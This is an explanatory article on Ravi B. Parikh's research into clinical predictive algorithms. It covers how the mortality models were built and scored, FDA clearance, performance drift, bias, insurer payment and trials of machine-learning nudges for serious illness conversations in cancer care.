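# Ravi B. Parikh on the oversight of clinical AI and on how clinicians and algorithms should work together

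## Who is Ravi Parikh, and what problem does this work address?

Ravi B. Parikh is a cancer physician and health policy researcher at Emory University in Atlanta who studies what happens when doctors receive predictions from software. These predictive algorithms use a patient's data to estimate how likely an event is, such as death within six months or a return to the hospital. Researchers and companies have built many of them, and plenty predict well, but there is much less evidence that patients do better once a hospital starts using one. Parikh's research and policy writing since 2019 has mostly concerned that gap.

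According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Ravi B. Parikh, MD, MPP, FACP*, Parikh earned a medical degree at Harvard and a master's in public policy at its Kennedy School, then did a residency at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and a cancer fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania. At Winship, Emory University's cancer center, Parikh treats patients, helps the center's leadership bring AI into patient care, and directs the Human-Algorithm Collaboration Lab, which moved with Parikh from Penn. The lab interviews clinicians about whether and how they would want to receive an algorithm's output, then runs trials. The trials count, for example, how many palliative care consultations or colon cancer screenings happen because of a tool, Parikh says in Emory's *Dr. Ravi Parikh Advances Ethical AI in Healthcare*. The ASCO Post's *Four Ways AI Is Transforming Patient Care* lists Parikh as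 editor-in-chief of *ASCO AI in Oncology*, a journal of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO).

Parikh also has financial ties to the industry. ASCO's disclosure page *Ravi Parikh* (2026), last updated on May 1, 2026, lists stock in the AI companies Onc.AI and Mendel AI, consulting for both companies as well as for ConcertAI and the insurer Humana, and research funding from Mendel AI to Parikh's institution. ASCO's undated disclosure for the trial abstract *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* also lists research funding from Humana.

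### Building and scoring a predictive algorithm

One of Parikh's own algorithms illustrates the steps. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) wanted to find patients at high risk of dying soon, so that doctors could talk with them about their goals and wishes before they died. They took the electronic records of 26,525 adults who had visited Penn's oncology clinics in the first half of 2016. For each patient, they picked one visit at random, gathered the data recorded before it, and checked whether the patient died in the 180 days after it. They turned the earlier data into 559 variables, including age, counts of diagnosis codes, and, for each common lab test, measures such as the latest, highest and lowest values and how much the results varied.

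The researchers then fitted three models to a random 70% of the patients, using a computer to search for the combinations of variables that best matched the known deaths. They tested the models on the other 30%. Testing on separate patients matters because a flexible model can partly memorize the cases it was fitted to. That happened here. One model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98 among the patients used to fit it, but 0.88 among the rest. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing would give 0.5.

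An AUC describes how well a model ranks people. A doctor in clinic needs a list of names, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. Two other measures describe the list. Sensitivity tells us what share of the patients who have the event the algorithm flagged in advance. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event.

In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will die within six months. The algorithm flags 60 patients, of whom 30 die. Its sensitivity is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its positive predictive value is 30 out of 60, or 50%. With a lower cutoff, the algorithm flags 200 patients, of whom 45 die. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but positive predictive value drops to 22.5%, and doctors face more than three false alarms for every true one. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is close to useless here, because the algorithm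 classifies 950 patients correctly at the first cutoff, and so would an algorithm that never flagged anyone.

The same caution applies to the real model, which had an accuracy of 96% among patients of whom 4% died. The death rates of flagged and unflagged patients are more informative. When Parikh and colleagues set the cutoff to flag 2% of patients, 51% of those flagged died within six months, compared with 3.4% of the rest. The list of flagged patients is useful but short, and the figures imply that it included only about a quarter of the patients who died.

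The team also gave 15 clinicians at a community practice printed lists of high-risk patients from an earlier version of one model. The clinicians judged 100 of the 171 patients they assessed to be suitable for a conversation about goals. The average predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the others on the lists, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone on the lists had a predicted risk above 30%, so the comparison is narrow, but within that group the clinicians evidently relied on something other than the size of the score.

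### The readmission dashboard

In *AI and Clinical Decision Support*, a talk to physicians at the University of Virginia, Parikh (2023) described first encountering this kind of software as a second-year resident in Boston. Parikh was starting on the inpatient cancer ward just after the hospital had moved to new records software from Epic. The screen showed each patient's name, room and reason for admission, and a column at the far end showed readmission risk in red, yellow or green. The colors came from a simple machine learning algorithm that scored well on the usual statistical measures.

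On rounds, Parikh told the senior oncologist that one patient had an 80% chance of readmission. The oncologist, who had never heard of the score, looked at it and bet that everyone on the floor had an 80% chance, since they were all cancer patients. They checked, and every patient was flagged red. Parikh remembers the response as "What am I supposed to do with this?" A doctor who followed the score would never discharge anyone, which the hospital's administrators would not accept. By the end of the first week, all the doctors had removed the score's column from their dashboards.

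This could happen even if the score was right. Cancer inpatients do often return to the hospital, and an algorithm can perform well across a whole hospital by telling them apart from healthier patients on other floors. That ability doesn't help on a ward where everyone is at high risk. The red mark also came with no suggested response, such as a follow-up call, a home visit or a later discharge. Parikh blames developers' habit of perfecting predictions and showing them to clinicians without working out how the clinicians should respond.

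Another possible explanation is that the score worked poorly for cancer patients. McComas, Jurkowski and colleagues found in *Utility of Epic Readmission Risk Score in Cancer Patients* that Epic's score did little better than chance at predicting which cancer patients would be readmitted. Parikh may have seen a different score, and a recollection of one week on one ward is not enough to show whether this explanation is right.

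A trial that Parikh discussed in the same talk illustrates the point better, because its algorithm worked. The trial tested a model that predicted blood clots in hospitalized children. In one arm, the model ran but nobody saw its output. In the other, blood specialists contacted the treating team about each high-risk child to discuss a preventive blood thinner. The rate of clots did not differ between the two arms, and Parikh used an analysis by F. Perry Wilson to explain why. Among children in the second arm who developed clots, the model had flagged 71 and missed six. The specialists recommended a blood thinner for 16 of the 71, and seven received one. Around 40% of the flags came on weekends, when usually no specialist was available to act on them, and some children had a medical reason to avoid the drug.

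Parikh thinks part of this was a failure of trust, but concedes that nobody really knows why the treating teams held back. Weekend staffing seems at least as important to measure as trust, and a more accurate model would not have fixed either one.

### Assistive and autonomous AI

Both tools are assistive AI, which gives information or a risk score to a clinician, who makes the decision. Autonomous AI makes a diagnosis or treatment decision without a clinician reviewing the case. In 2023 Parikh told the Virginia audience that most AI in clinical use was assistive and that autonomous examples were rare.

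When software decides alone, a test should mainly establish whether it is right more often than a human would be. Assistive AI leaves the decision to a clinician, so it can help a patient only by changing what the clinician does. Parikh therefore argues that trust matters even more than accuracy for assistive AI, since even a perfectly accurate tool would not improve patients' health if no doctor believed it.

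That standard would be dangerous on its own, because doctors can do more damage by trusting a bad algorithm than by deleting it. But Parikh's idea of trust has conditions. Before deploying an algorithm, the lab asks whether it is fair to different groups of patients, whether it is reliable outside the setting where it was developed, whether it keeps data private and secure, who is accountable for its mistakes, and whether a clinician can find out what goes into a prediction and why the algorithm made it.

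According to Parikh, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates assistive AI less stringently than autonomous AI. It often clears assistive tools without a randomized trial or any other prospective trial, based on statistical measures instead of clinical ones. Some tools need no clearance because a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

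The legal line differs somewhat from Parikh's conceptual one. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyzes medical images cannot use the exemption, so a program that points out suspicious spots to a radiologist is assistive but still a device. Some risk scores can qualify. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG, gives the FDA's example of software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data such as smoking history, blood pressure and lab results. That software can escape device rules, but it loses the exemption if it predicts an imminent event. Oversight of some assistive tools has also become lighter since Parikh described it. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate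 and the software meets the other criteria.

### Clearance and kinds of evidence

Most AI tools that count as devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a legally marketed device, called the predicate, and shows that the new product is substantially equivalent to it. The comparison covers intended use, design, performance and safety, among other things, but the two products need not be identical. Under FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, the predicate can be a device that is no longer sold.

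Parikh was the principal investigator of *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices it had cleared by July 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7%) were cleared through the 510(k) route. Lin, Jain and colleagues object that this route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. A device can be cleared by comparison with an earlier device that was itself never rigorously tested, and small risks can accumulate from one generation to the next.

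The evidence that manufacturers reported was mostly retrospective, meaning that they tested the device on existing data. A prospective trial plans its measurements in advance and follows what happens once a tool is in use. Lin and colleagues found 305 summaries that disclosed the timing of data collection. Of those, 252 relied on retrospective data, 49 on prospective data and four on both. Six devices had data from a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Three devices had results on patient outcomes such as survival. Manufacturers may have sent the FDA more than the summaries show, so these counts could be somewhat low.

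An algorithm can perform better on old data than it does in practice. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Man vs. Machine*, a 2019 interview with Parikh and the Penn health policy professor Amol Navathe, Navathe gave the example of software that detects sepsis, a severe and sometimes fatal infection. The software learns from records in which a worried doctor has already ordered antibiotics and blood cultures, so it could do very well on past cases but give doctors at the bedside only information they already suspected. Performance can also drop when conditions change after the data were collected. When fewer patients came in for lab tests in the spring of 2020, the sensitivity of Parikh's mortality model fell sharply.

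Even prospective data may leave open the main question of whether a model changes patients' care. Before using the mortality model in care, Parikh's group ran it silently in the live records system. About half of the high-risk patients died within six months, compared with about 2% of the low-risk ones. The predictions held up in real time, but they had not yet changed any patient's care, and the lab tested whether they would in later trials.

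It is harder to establish how much harm comes from thin evidence. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at 903 AI devices and found recalls for 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But only 43 devices were recalled. After the researchers accounted for other differences, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Recalls are also a crude measure, since a tool that doctors ignore may never cause a problem that prompts a recall.

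Since a 2019 article in *Science*, Parikh and co-authors have argued that clinical AI tools should first be tested prospectively in the clinics where they will be used. They say designers should build each tool around the person who will act on its output, who may be a nurse or social worker rather than a doctor. They also want regulators' approval and insurers' payment to depend on evidence that patients benefit.

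## What should regulators, hospitals and payers require of clinical AI?

Parikh wrote the *Science* article with Amol Navathe and Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. It proposed five standards for predictive algorithms. Medical Xpress' *Health policy analysts call for more stringent rules for AI medical applications* (2019) lists them as meaningful endpoints, appropriate benchmarks, clear specifications for the input data, interventions tied to the algorithm's findings, and regular audits. Navathe told Knowledge at Wharton that the aim was to hold algorithms to the standards that drugs and devices must already meet.

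### The five standards

An endpoint is the result researchers use to judge a tool in a study. The authors want endpoints that matter to patients, and Glickman (2019), in *Rise of the Machines in Cancer and Other Areas of Health Care*, gives survival, length of hospital stay and misdiagnosis as examples. The maker of software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans could report how often the software is right, how much sooner patients get treatment, or how many patients avoid disability. Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, cite a 45% reduction in the time to treatment for one such program, Viz LVO. That is much better evidence than an accuracy figure, because delay destroys brain tissue, but it doesn't measure how many patients recovered.

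A benchmark is what a study compares the algorithm with. Developers often compare it with a doctor. For assistive AI, Glickman explains, the useful comparison is between a doctor who has the algorithm, a doctor who doesn't, and the algorithm alone. Testing the doctor and the algorithm separately isn't enough to predict how they will perform together. If doctors catch 70 of 100 cases and an algorithm catches 80, doctors who use the algorithm might catch 88 if they and the algorithm tend to miss different patients, or 71 if they ignore it.

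A poor benchmark would make Navathe's sepsis alert look more useful than it is, because the alert tells doctors what they already suspect. Navathe imagines the doctor replying, "Well, duh. That's why I ordered those tests." The example is realistic, since Epic's widely used sepsis model took antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. One remedy is to build a second model that uses only what clinicians have already done. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* took this approach and argued that an algorithm needs to beat such a model before it can guide decisions about individual patients. If it can't, it may only be repeating what the doctor already suspects.

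The standard on input data addresses whether an algorithm can work outside the place that built it. If a model uses a patient's latest albumin level, another hospital needs to know how old the result can be and what to enter if there isn't one. Clear specifications allow other hospitals to test the algorithm, but don't guarantee that it will pass. Parikh and Helmchen warn that a sepsis tool built on one institution's data may do worse at another. In the Wharton interview, Parikh compared the problem to Amazon's facial recognition software, which was accurate for white men but performed poorly for women and minorities.

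The authors also want developers to say what should happen after a prediction. Glickman notes, for example, that predicting a surgical complication doesn't help if nobody can do anything about it. The readmission score on Parikh's ward in Boston would have failed this standard. The standard would also make it clearer to hospitals that a score is only part of what they need. If a trial shows that a risk score plus a nurse's phone call keeps patients out of the hospital, a hospital that buys the score but doesn't hire the nurse has no evidence that the score alone will work.

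### Audits and performance drift

The argument for auditing algorithms is that they can pass every test and then get worse, as Parikh's own mortality model did. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined the model's scores for 237,336 cancer visits at Penn in 2019 and 2020. Penn was using the model to prompt serious illness conversations with patients whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days was above 10%.

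Before the pandemic, the model flagged 58.8% of the patients who went on to die within that time. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%. Those figures use each patient's first visit in each period. When the researchers picked a random visit instead, the drop was smaller but still large, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

The researchers mostly blame missing blood tests. The share of visits with no prior lab results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and in the later period those visits had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the rest. Patients who skip blood tests are often healthier, so some of those low scores were surely right. But overall death rates stayed similar while the share of visits the model marked as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%, which is hard to explain if the scores were still accurate. Video and phone visits also became much more common, but their scores were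 only slightly lower than those for in-person visits.

A routine check might have missed all this. The later journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that neither overall discrimination (measured by the AUC) nor calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual death rates) declined markedly. If most patients' scores fall together, their ranking and the AUC barely change, but fewer patients reach the 10% cutoff that triggers a prompt. An audit therefore has to check the algorithm at the cutoff clinicians use.

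In a second study from Parikh's group, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million veterans to predict hospitalization or death within 90 days. Among the veterans with the top 10% of scores, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,288 more false positives.

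However, hospitalizations and deaths also became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. The score flags roughly the same share of veterans every year, so it produces more false positives when fewer of them are hospitalized or die. It identified about 48% of the events in both years. Based on those figures, positive predictive value would have dropped to about 14.4% even if the score had ranked veterans as well as before, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. The fall in events is also consistent with the study's finding that rebuilding the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

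The extra false positives used up resources whatever caused them, but the remedy depends on the cause. The Penn model needed retraining or a new cutoff, while the veterans' score may just have needed to flag fewer people. A hospital can't tell which remedy it needs from an audit that reports only a drop in one number.

### Bias

Another reason for audits, according to Glickman, is that bias may only become visible once a tool is used on many patients. Later in 2019, Parikh wrote about bias with Navathe and Stephanie Teeple, then an MD-PhD candidate at Penn. *Addressing Bias in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Parikh, Teeple and Navathe, 2019) argues that AI can spread existing biases but may also help to counteract them. Their example of AI that helps is software that flags a questionable opioid prescription at the end of a primary care clinician's day, as Levins (2019) reports in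 *Recognizing and Addressing Bias in Health Care AI/Algorithms*.

In the 2023 Virginia talk, Parikh gave two examples of how the harmful kind arises. In one, a large insurer chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted their costs instead of how sick they were. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients because they used the health system differently, so they had to be sicker to qualify. The algorithm may have predicted costs accurately, but its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

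The other example involves missing data. Doctors order genetic tests less often for African American women with breast cancer, even after accounting for underlying risk. Some algorithms estimate a missing result instead of declining to make a prediction, which could make a patient's risk look lower than it is. Checking overall accuracy would not catch either problem. An auditor would have to compare groups and, in the insurer's case, also use a measure of sickness other than cost.

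### Trials, updates and the FDA

One objection to requiring good trials is that they are slow and expensive, especially when they use meaningful endpoints. Suppose that 10% of patients die under usual care and an algorithm could cut that to 9%. A simple randomized trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need only about 700 in each group if the endpoint were the share of patients who have a serious illness conversation and the tool raised that share from 10% to 15%. Researchers will naturally prefer the smaller trial, but someone then has to show separately that the conversations help.

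In the Wharton interview, Navathe said that developers shouldn't face clinical trial standards early on, because that would stifle innovation, but should face them before wide use. Parikh has also accepted endpoints other than health. In the Virginia talk, he described a planned trial of software that helps staff find patients eligible for cancer trials, with the time spent on each patient's chart as the main outcome. That measure seems right for a tool meant to save time, but it would be a weak basis for approving software whose developers claim it prevents deaths.

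Software also changes faster than trials finish, so a two-year study may test a version that nobody uses anymore. US law has partly addressed this since December 2022 by letting manufacturers ask the FDA to authorize a plan that describes future changes to a device and how they will test them. Once the plan is authorized, they can make those changes without a new submission each time. This helps with deliberate updates, but much less with a model like Penn's, which stayed the same while the patients' data changed.

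In 2019, Knowledge at Wharton asked Parikh whether the FDA could handle overseeing clinical AI, and Parikh said, "Yes, I'm confident." Parikh cited the 21st Century Cures Act and the FDA's Digital Health Innovation Action Plan, which Parikh described as an incubator that would bring promising tools to market in ways that showed they improved patient outcomes.

Neither the Cures Act nor the action plan has worked out that way. The Cures Act removed some decision support software from the FDA's authority. The action plan led to a pilot program for precertifying software companies, which the FDA ended in 2022 after concluding that it would need new legal powers to go further. By 2025 Parikh was publicly criticizing how the agency clears AI devices.

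The FDA's current rules fall well short of the five standards. A device can get 510(k) clearance without a prospective trial or any evidence about patients' health, and some decision support software needs no clearance. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions once a device is on sale, but they are unlikely to report that a mortality model has started flagging fewer patients. Navathe said in 2019 that a lot of the data on how algorithms perform in practice might not get back to the FDA and that health systems would have to help.

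### What hospitals can do

Parikh's first advice to hospitals is to test each tool on their own patients before using it. In the Virginia talk, Parikh said that vendors tend to quote results from places with unusually complete data, and that Penn often found its own data inadequate for a product. Parikh's lab runs purchased algorithms silently at first to check the vendor's figures. Parikh is wary of companies that offer their software for free because they may mainly want the patients' data.

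An audience member asked whether hospitals should be barred from using models built elsewhere. Parikh would instead require external validation at each hospital, because he thought a ban would shut out many potentially good tools. Some products, such as those based on genetic sequencing panels, should work fairly well across hospitals because their inputs are similar from one platform to the next.

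Hospitals should also have a central body that chooses which tools to pursue and sets rules for monitoring them, with a named person whom clinicians can contact when an algorithm gets something wrong. Otherwise the doctor may be left with the blame. In a 2021 article described by Penn LDI, Parikh, George Maliha and colleagues argued that existing case law suggests physicians bear the burden of errors resulting from an algorithm's output. Parikh also likes the "nutrition label" that a Duke University team designed for its sepsis model. The label lists the model's inputs, performance, intended use and the settings where doctors shouldn't rely on it.

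After the veterans' study, Parikh became more specific about monitoring. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, he says hospitals should budget for it or make sure vendors provide it, and should decide in advance when they will recalibrate or suspend an algorithm. They should also watch the inputs, such as the share of patients with missing lab results, because these can change before anyone knows which patients have died. Watching the inputs would have been useful at Penn, where it takes six months to find out whether a prediction was right.

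This is a lot to ask of a small hospital, which may lack both the money and enough patients to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose a hospital checks a mortality model against 30 deaths and finds that it flagged 18 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 78%, so the hospital could easily miss a decline as large as the one at Penn. Small hospitals would probably have to pool their results or rely on a larger system's audits, which weakens the case for leaving validation to each hospital.

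### How insurers should pay

Insurers can also demand evidence by deciding what they pay for. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying for individual AI tools in 2020. It paid per use, as it often does for devices. A hospital could receive up to $1,040 for using Viz LVO, on top of its usual payment for treating a stroke. Medicare paid for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, through a billing code. Parikh and Lorens Helmchen, of George Washington University, counted at least eight AI devices that Medicare paid for in 2022, although their table marks three as candidates.

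They argue that per-use payment may encourage overuse when the fee exceeds the combined value of the medical benefit to the patient and the time saved for clinicians. AI is especially prone to this because each additional run costs little and can happen without a clinician deciding to use it. In an invented example, an insurer pays $50 each time a hospital runs an AI tool on a scan, and each run costs the hospital $2.

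| Patient | Medical benefit | Time saved | Total value | Fee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Has symptoms | $60 | $10 | $70 | $50 |
| Low risk | $5 | $10 | $15 | $50 |
| No reason to check | −$30 | $10 | −$20 | $50 |

The benefit for the last patient is negative because false alarms lead to needless tests and treatment. The hospital makes $48 on every patient, so it has a reason to run the tool on all of them.

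Parikh and Helmchen's condition doesn't distinguish the low-risk patient from the patient with no reason to check, because the fee exceeds the value for both. Running the tool on the low-risk patient is worth doing, since it produces $15 of value for $2, and the only problem is that the insurer pays too much. Running it on the patient with no reason to check does harm. If the insurer cut the fee to $10, it would stop overpaying for the low-risk patient, but the hospital would still make $8 from the harmful use, so the insurer would also need rules about which patients qualify.

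It isn't clear how much overuse per-use payment has caused. Parikh and Helmchen wrote that it might take years to find out. They relied on evidence from other technologies, such as a link between lower imaging fees and fewer unnecessary scans. Some tools may need to be used more. By their figures, only 30% to 60% of Medicare patients with diabetes get the recommended eye screening. A fee that encourages clinics to offer it could do a lot of good.

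They describe five alternatives, which insurers could combine:

- Insurers pay nothing extra for AI, and hospitals buy it only if it saves or earns them enough. Manufacturers could share the risk. One maker of heart devices has offered rebates of up to 45% when a patient needs a repeat procedure.
- Insurers pay more when a tool keeps improving results, such as the time it takes to treat a stroke. England's health service has used a similar method, holding back 2.5% of hospital payments until hospitals meet agreed goals.
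- Insurers or regulators promise a prize for the first tool that solves a specified problem, and the winner publishes its code so that others can improve on it.
- Insurers pay extra for a new tool for a limited time, then fold its cost into the standard payment for treating the condition. Medicare does this for two to three years with certain kidney failure drugs.
- Insurers pay more for tools that work across different hospitals and groups of patients.

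Paying nothing extra is the simplest option, and Parikh and Helmchen think hospitals may judge a tool's value better than insurers can. But they concede that this approach won't work for every device. Inadequate payment could discourage useful technology in its early years, as they say happened with telemedicine. A hospital may also see no financial return from a tool that helps patients. Their example is software that lets doctors spend 20% less time reviewing records, which shortens patients' waits right away but may take much longer to save the hospital money.

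Manufacturers also complain that they need to know roughly what they will earn before they invest in a product and its trials. Payment by results is the hardest of the five to reconcile with this, because a company's income would depend partly on whether hospitals had enough staff to act on its alerts, and results at a small hospital would vary by chance. Temporary extra payment fits better because it gives the company a known fee for a few years and gives the insurer time to collect evidence.

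Medicare's add-on payment to hospitals, the kind Viz LVO received, already has some of these features. Parikh and Helmchen say it is for technologies that raise the cost of care and offer a substantial clinical benefit. US law limits it to two or three years, after which the hospital has to cover the tool from its standard payment. Billing codes like the one for IDx-DR have no end date. Parikh and Helmchen point out that the cost of running AI should fall as computing gets cheaper, so an insurer that never revisits its fees would overpay by more each year.

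## What have Parikh's own trials found about clinicians working with algorithms?

Parikh argued in 2023 that trust matters more than accuracy for assistive AI, but he also set a limit on that trust. According to HealthExec's *AI experts to med students*, he told medical students to treat an algorithm's output as one data point alongside others, such as lab results and how the patient looks, because clinicians have intuition "that the algorithm is never going to see."

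That advice is hard to test because a doctor who considers a score and sensibly decides against it looks the same in the data as one who never read it. Parikh's trials with patients have mostly measured the simpler question of whether clinicians take a recommended step more often when software identifies the patients who may need it.

### The conversation trial at Penn

Parikh's group built its mortality model to prompt serious illness conversations about patients' goals, values and wishes. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested it in nine Penn cancer clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Every Thursday, the model scored the patients due in clinic the following week. Clinicians then received:

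- an email with the number of conversations they had documented in the past four weeks and a comparison with their peers
- a link to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days, leaving out anyone below 10%
- a text message on the morning of each listed patient's visit, suggesting a conversation.

Parikh has described this as a five-part intervention. He counts the performance report and peer comparison separately and includes a step in which clinicians committed in advance to a conversation. In the published design, that step was closer to a default, since clinicians got the text unless they ticked a box to decline it or the patient had had a conversation in the past two months. The limit of six was for doctors such as pancreatic cancer specialists, most of whose patients might be above the 10% cutoff.

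The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, but in random order. No clinic had it for the first four weeks. Two groups of clinics then started every four weeks until all eight groups were using it. Researchers can compare clinics that have started with clinics still waiting, and each clinic with its own earlier record. This design suits a hospital that wants to give everyone the tool. But the intervention data come later, on average, than the control data, so the analysis has to adjust for anything else that changed over time. The mix of patients can also differ between the two periods. Because of when it started, the gastrointestinal cancer clinic accounted for 5% of the control visits and 20% of the intervention visits.

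Clinicians documented conversations for 3.6% of high-risk visits in the control periods and 15.2% in the intervention periods. Across all visits, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. In *How Machine Learning Based Nudges Can Improve Cancer Care*, Parikh wrote that all patients with cancer should have these conversations and that 15% was still much too low.

Conversations also became more common among patients the model hadn't flagged, rising from about 0.8% to 2.8% of their visits, based on the published counts. These patients had slightly more than half of all conversations in the intervention periods. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about prognosis. The emails may also have contributed, since their counts included conversations with any patient.

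Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. The rate of conversations at high-risk visits was 3.4% before the intervention and 13.5% after it. No control clinics remained after week 16, so the longer comparison relies heavily on the difference between rates before and after the intervention. The odds of a conversation rose about 4.5-fold in the raw figures. Adjusting for clinic and time period lowered the estimate to 2.6-fold, which is still substantial.

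The follow-up also looked at end-of-life care, with hospital and drug treatment data for 1,188 patients who died and hospice data for 856.

| Outcome | Control | Intervention |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Death in the hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Average days in hospice | 23.9 | 25.5 |

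Only the fall in cancer drug treatment was statistically significant, and that result is fragile. In the control group, 24 of 231 patients were treated, compared with 72 of 957 in the intervention group. Without adjustment, that difference could easily be due to chance. Adjustment raised the estimated fall in the odds of treatment from about 30% to 75%. Among the high-risk patients, whom the texts were about, the adjusted fall was not quite significant.

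Parikh told the Virginia audience that the intervention had helped minority patients more because they had started with fewer conversations. But in the published analysis, Manz and colleagues found no significant difference in effect by race or ethnicity. They did find a larger effect among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

By the standards Parikh sets for other developers, the trial does well on its comparator because it compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. It does less well on setting because it took place in the health system where the group built the model. Its main endpoint was a note in the medical record. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, so they had to rely on earlier studies for evidence that the conversations help.

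### How much did the algorithm contribute?

After the trial, the researchers interviewed 25 of the clinicians. *Oncologist Perceptions of Algorithm-Based Nudges to Prompt Early Serious Illness Communication* (2022) reports that the clinicians found the peer comparisons, performance reports and prompts to document conversations helpful. They disliked the frequency and tone of the texts, and said the algorithm worked better for some cancers than others. Parikh concluded that the most helpful features did not involve machine learning.

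Clinicians who treated breast and blood cancers complained of false positives in particular. One specialist in blood cancers explained that patients with these cancers are often admitted to the hospital for planned procedures such as stem cell transplants. The model flagged some of them because of those admissions, although they weren't especially sick.

The interviews also point to a problem with the endpoint, because some clinicians felt they had already been having these conversations and had only started documenting them. A later trial at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, led by Christopher Manz, suggests that conversations are often missing from the designated part of the record. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* reports that 10.7% of patients in the trial's control group had a conversation recorded there. The figure was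 22.6% when software also searched the free text of doctors' notes.

Peer comparison as such can't easily explain the increase at Penn, although clinicians there gave it most of the credit. Every clinic had already been getting weekly emails with performance reports and peer comparisons for about a year, and kept getting them while it waited for the intervention. The trial therefore compared the old emails with new emails plus the lists and texts. The new emails were worded differently, which may have helped.

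The trial still can't separate the effect of the algorithm's predictions from that of the nudges, because it had no group of clinicians who got the same emails, lists and texts about patients chosen in a simpler way. Texts about every patient with stage 4 cancer might have worked equally well, or doctors might have found so many texts unbearable.

The group's next trial didn't have such an arm either. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, enrolled 4,450 patients whose predicted risk of death was at least 10%. Penn had kept the text reminders running because they seemed to work, so all the clinicians received them. The researchers randomized teams of clinicians to get weekly peer comparisons or not, and separately randomized patients to get or not get a three-question electronic survey meant to prepare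 them for a conversation. This factorial design produced four groups.

Within six months, 11.2% of patients in the group with only text reminders had a documented conversation. Adding either peer comparisons or the patient survey gave 11.5%, and adding both gave 14.1%. The two additions together raised the rate by more than their separate effects would predict, but this result only just reached statistical significance (estimated ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.40). The additions did not change referrals to palliative care or the rate of aggressive treatment near death.

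Comparing the additions with a program already in use was a demanding and sensible test. Peer comparison alone did not improve on that program, although clinicians praised it. Doctors who had seen such reports for years may have had little left to learn from them. The trial covered community practices as well as hospitals, but all of them belonged to Penn's cancer center.

The patients' survey answers also make it harder to count less treatment near death as a success. Of those who responded, 62% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Stopping chemotherapy may be right for many dying patients, but a lower treatment rate doesn't show whether each patient got what they wanted.

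Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues came closer to testing predictions alone in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a study that used written descriptions of patients. They found that predictions made clinicians' estimates of prognosis more accurate but didn't change their decisions about palliative care or planning for future care. Accuracy improved more when clinicians saw the absolute risk than when they saw only a comparison with a reference point.

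In *What's the Best Way to Present AI Clinical Decision Support Outputs?*, Parikh took this to mean that accuracy perhaps matters less than how hospitals present predictions and fit them into clinicians' work. The study only partly supports this view, because changing the presentation also had little effect on decisions. It does suggest that the Penn model would have had much less effect if the researchers had simply displayed its scores.

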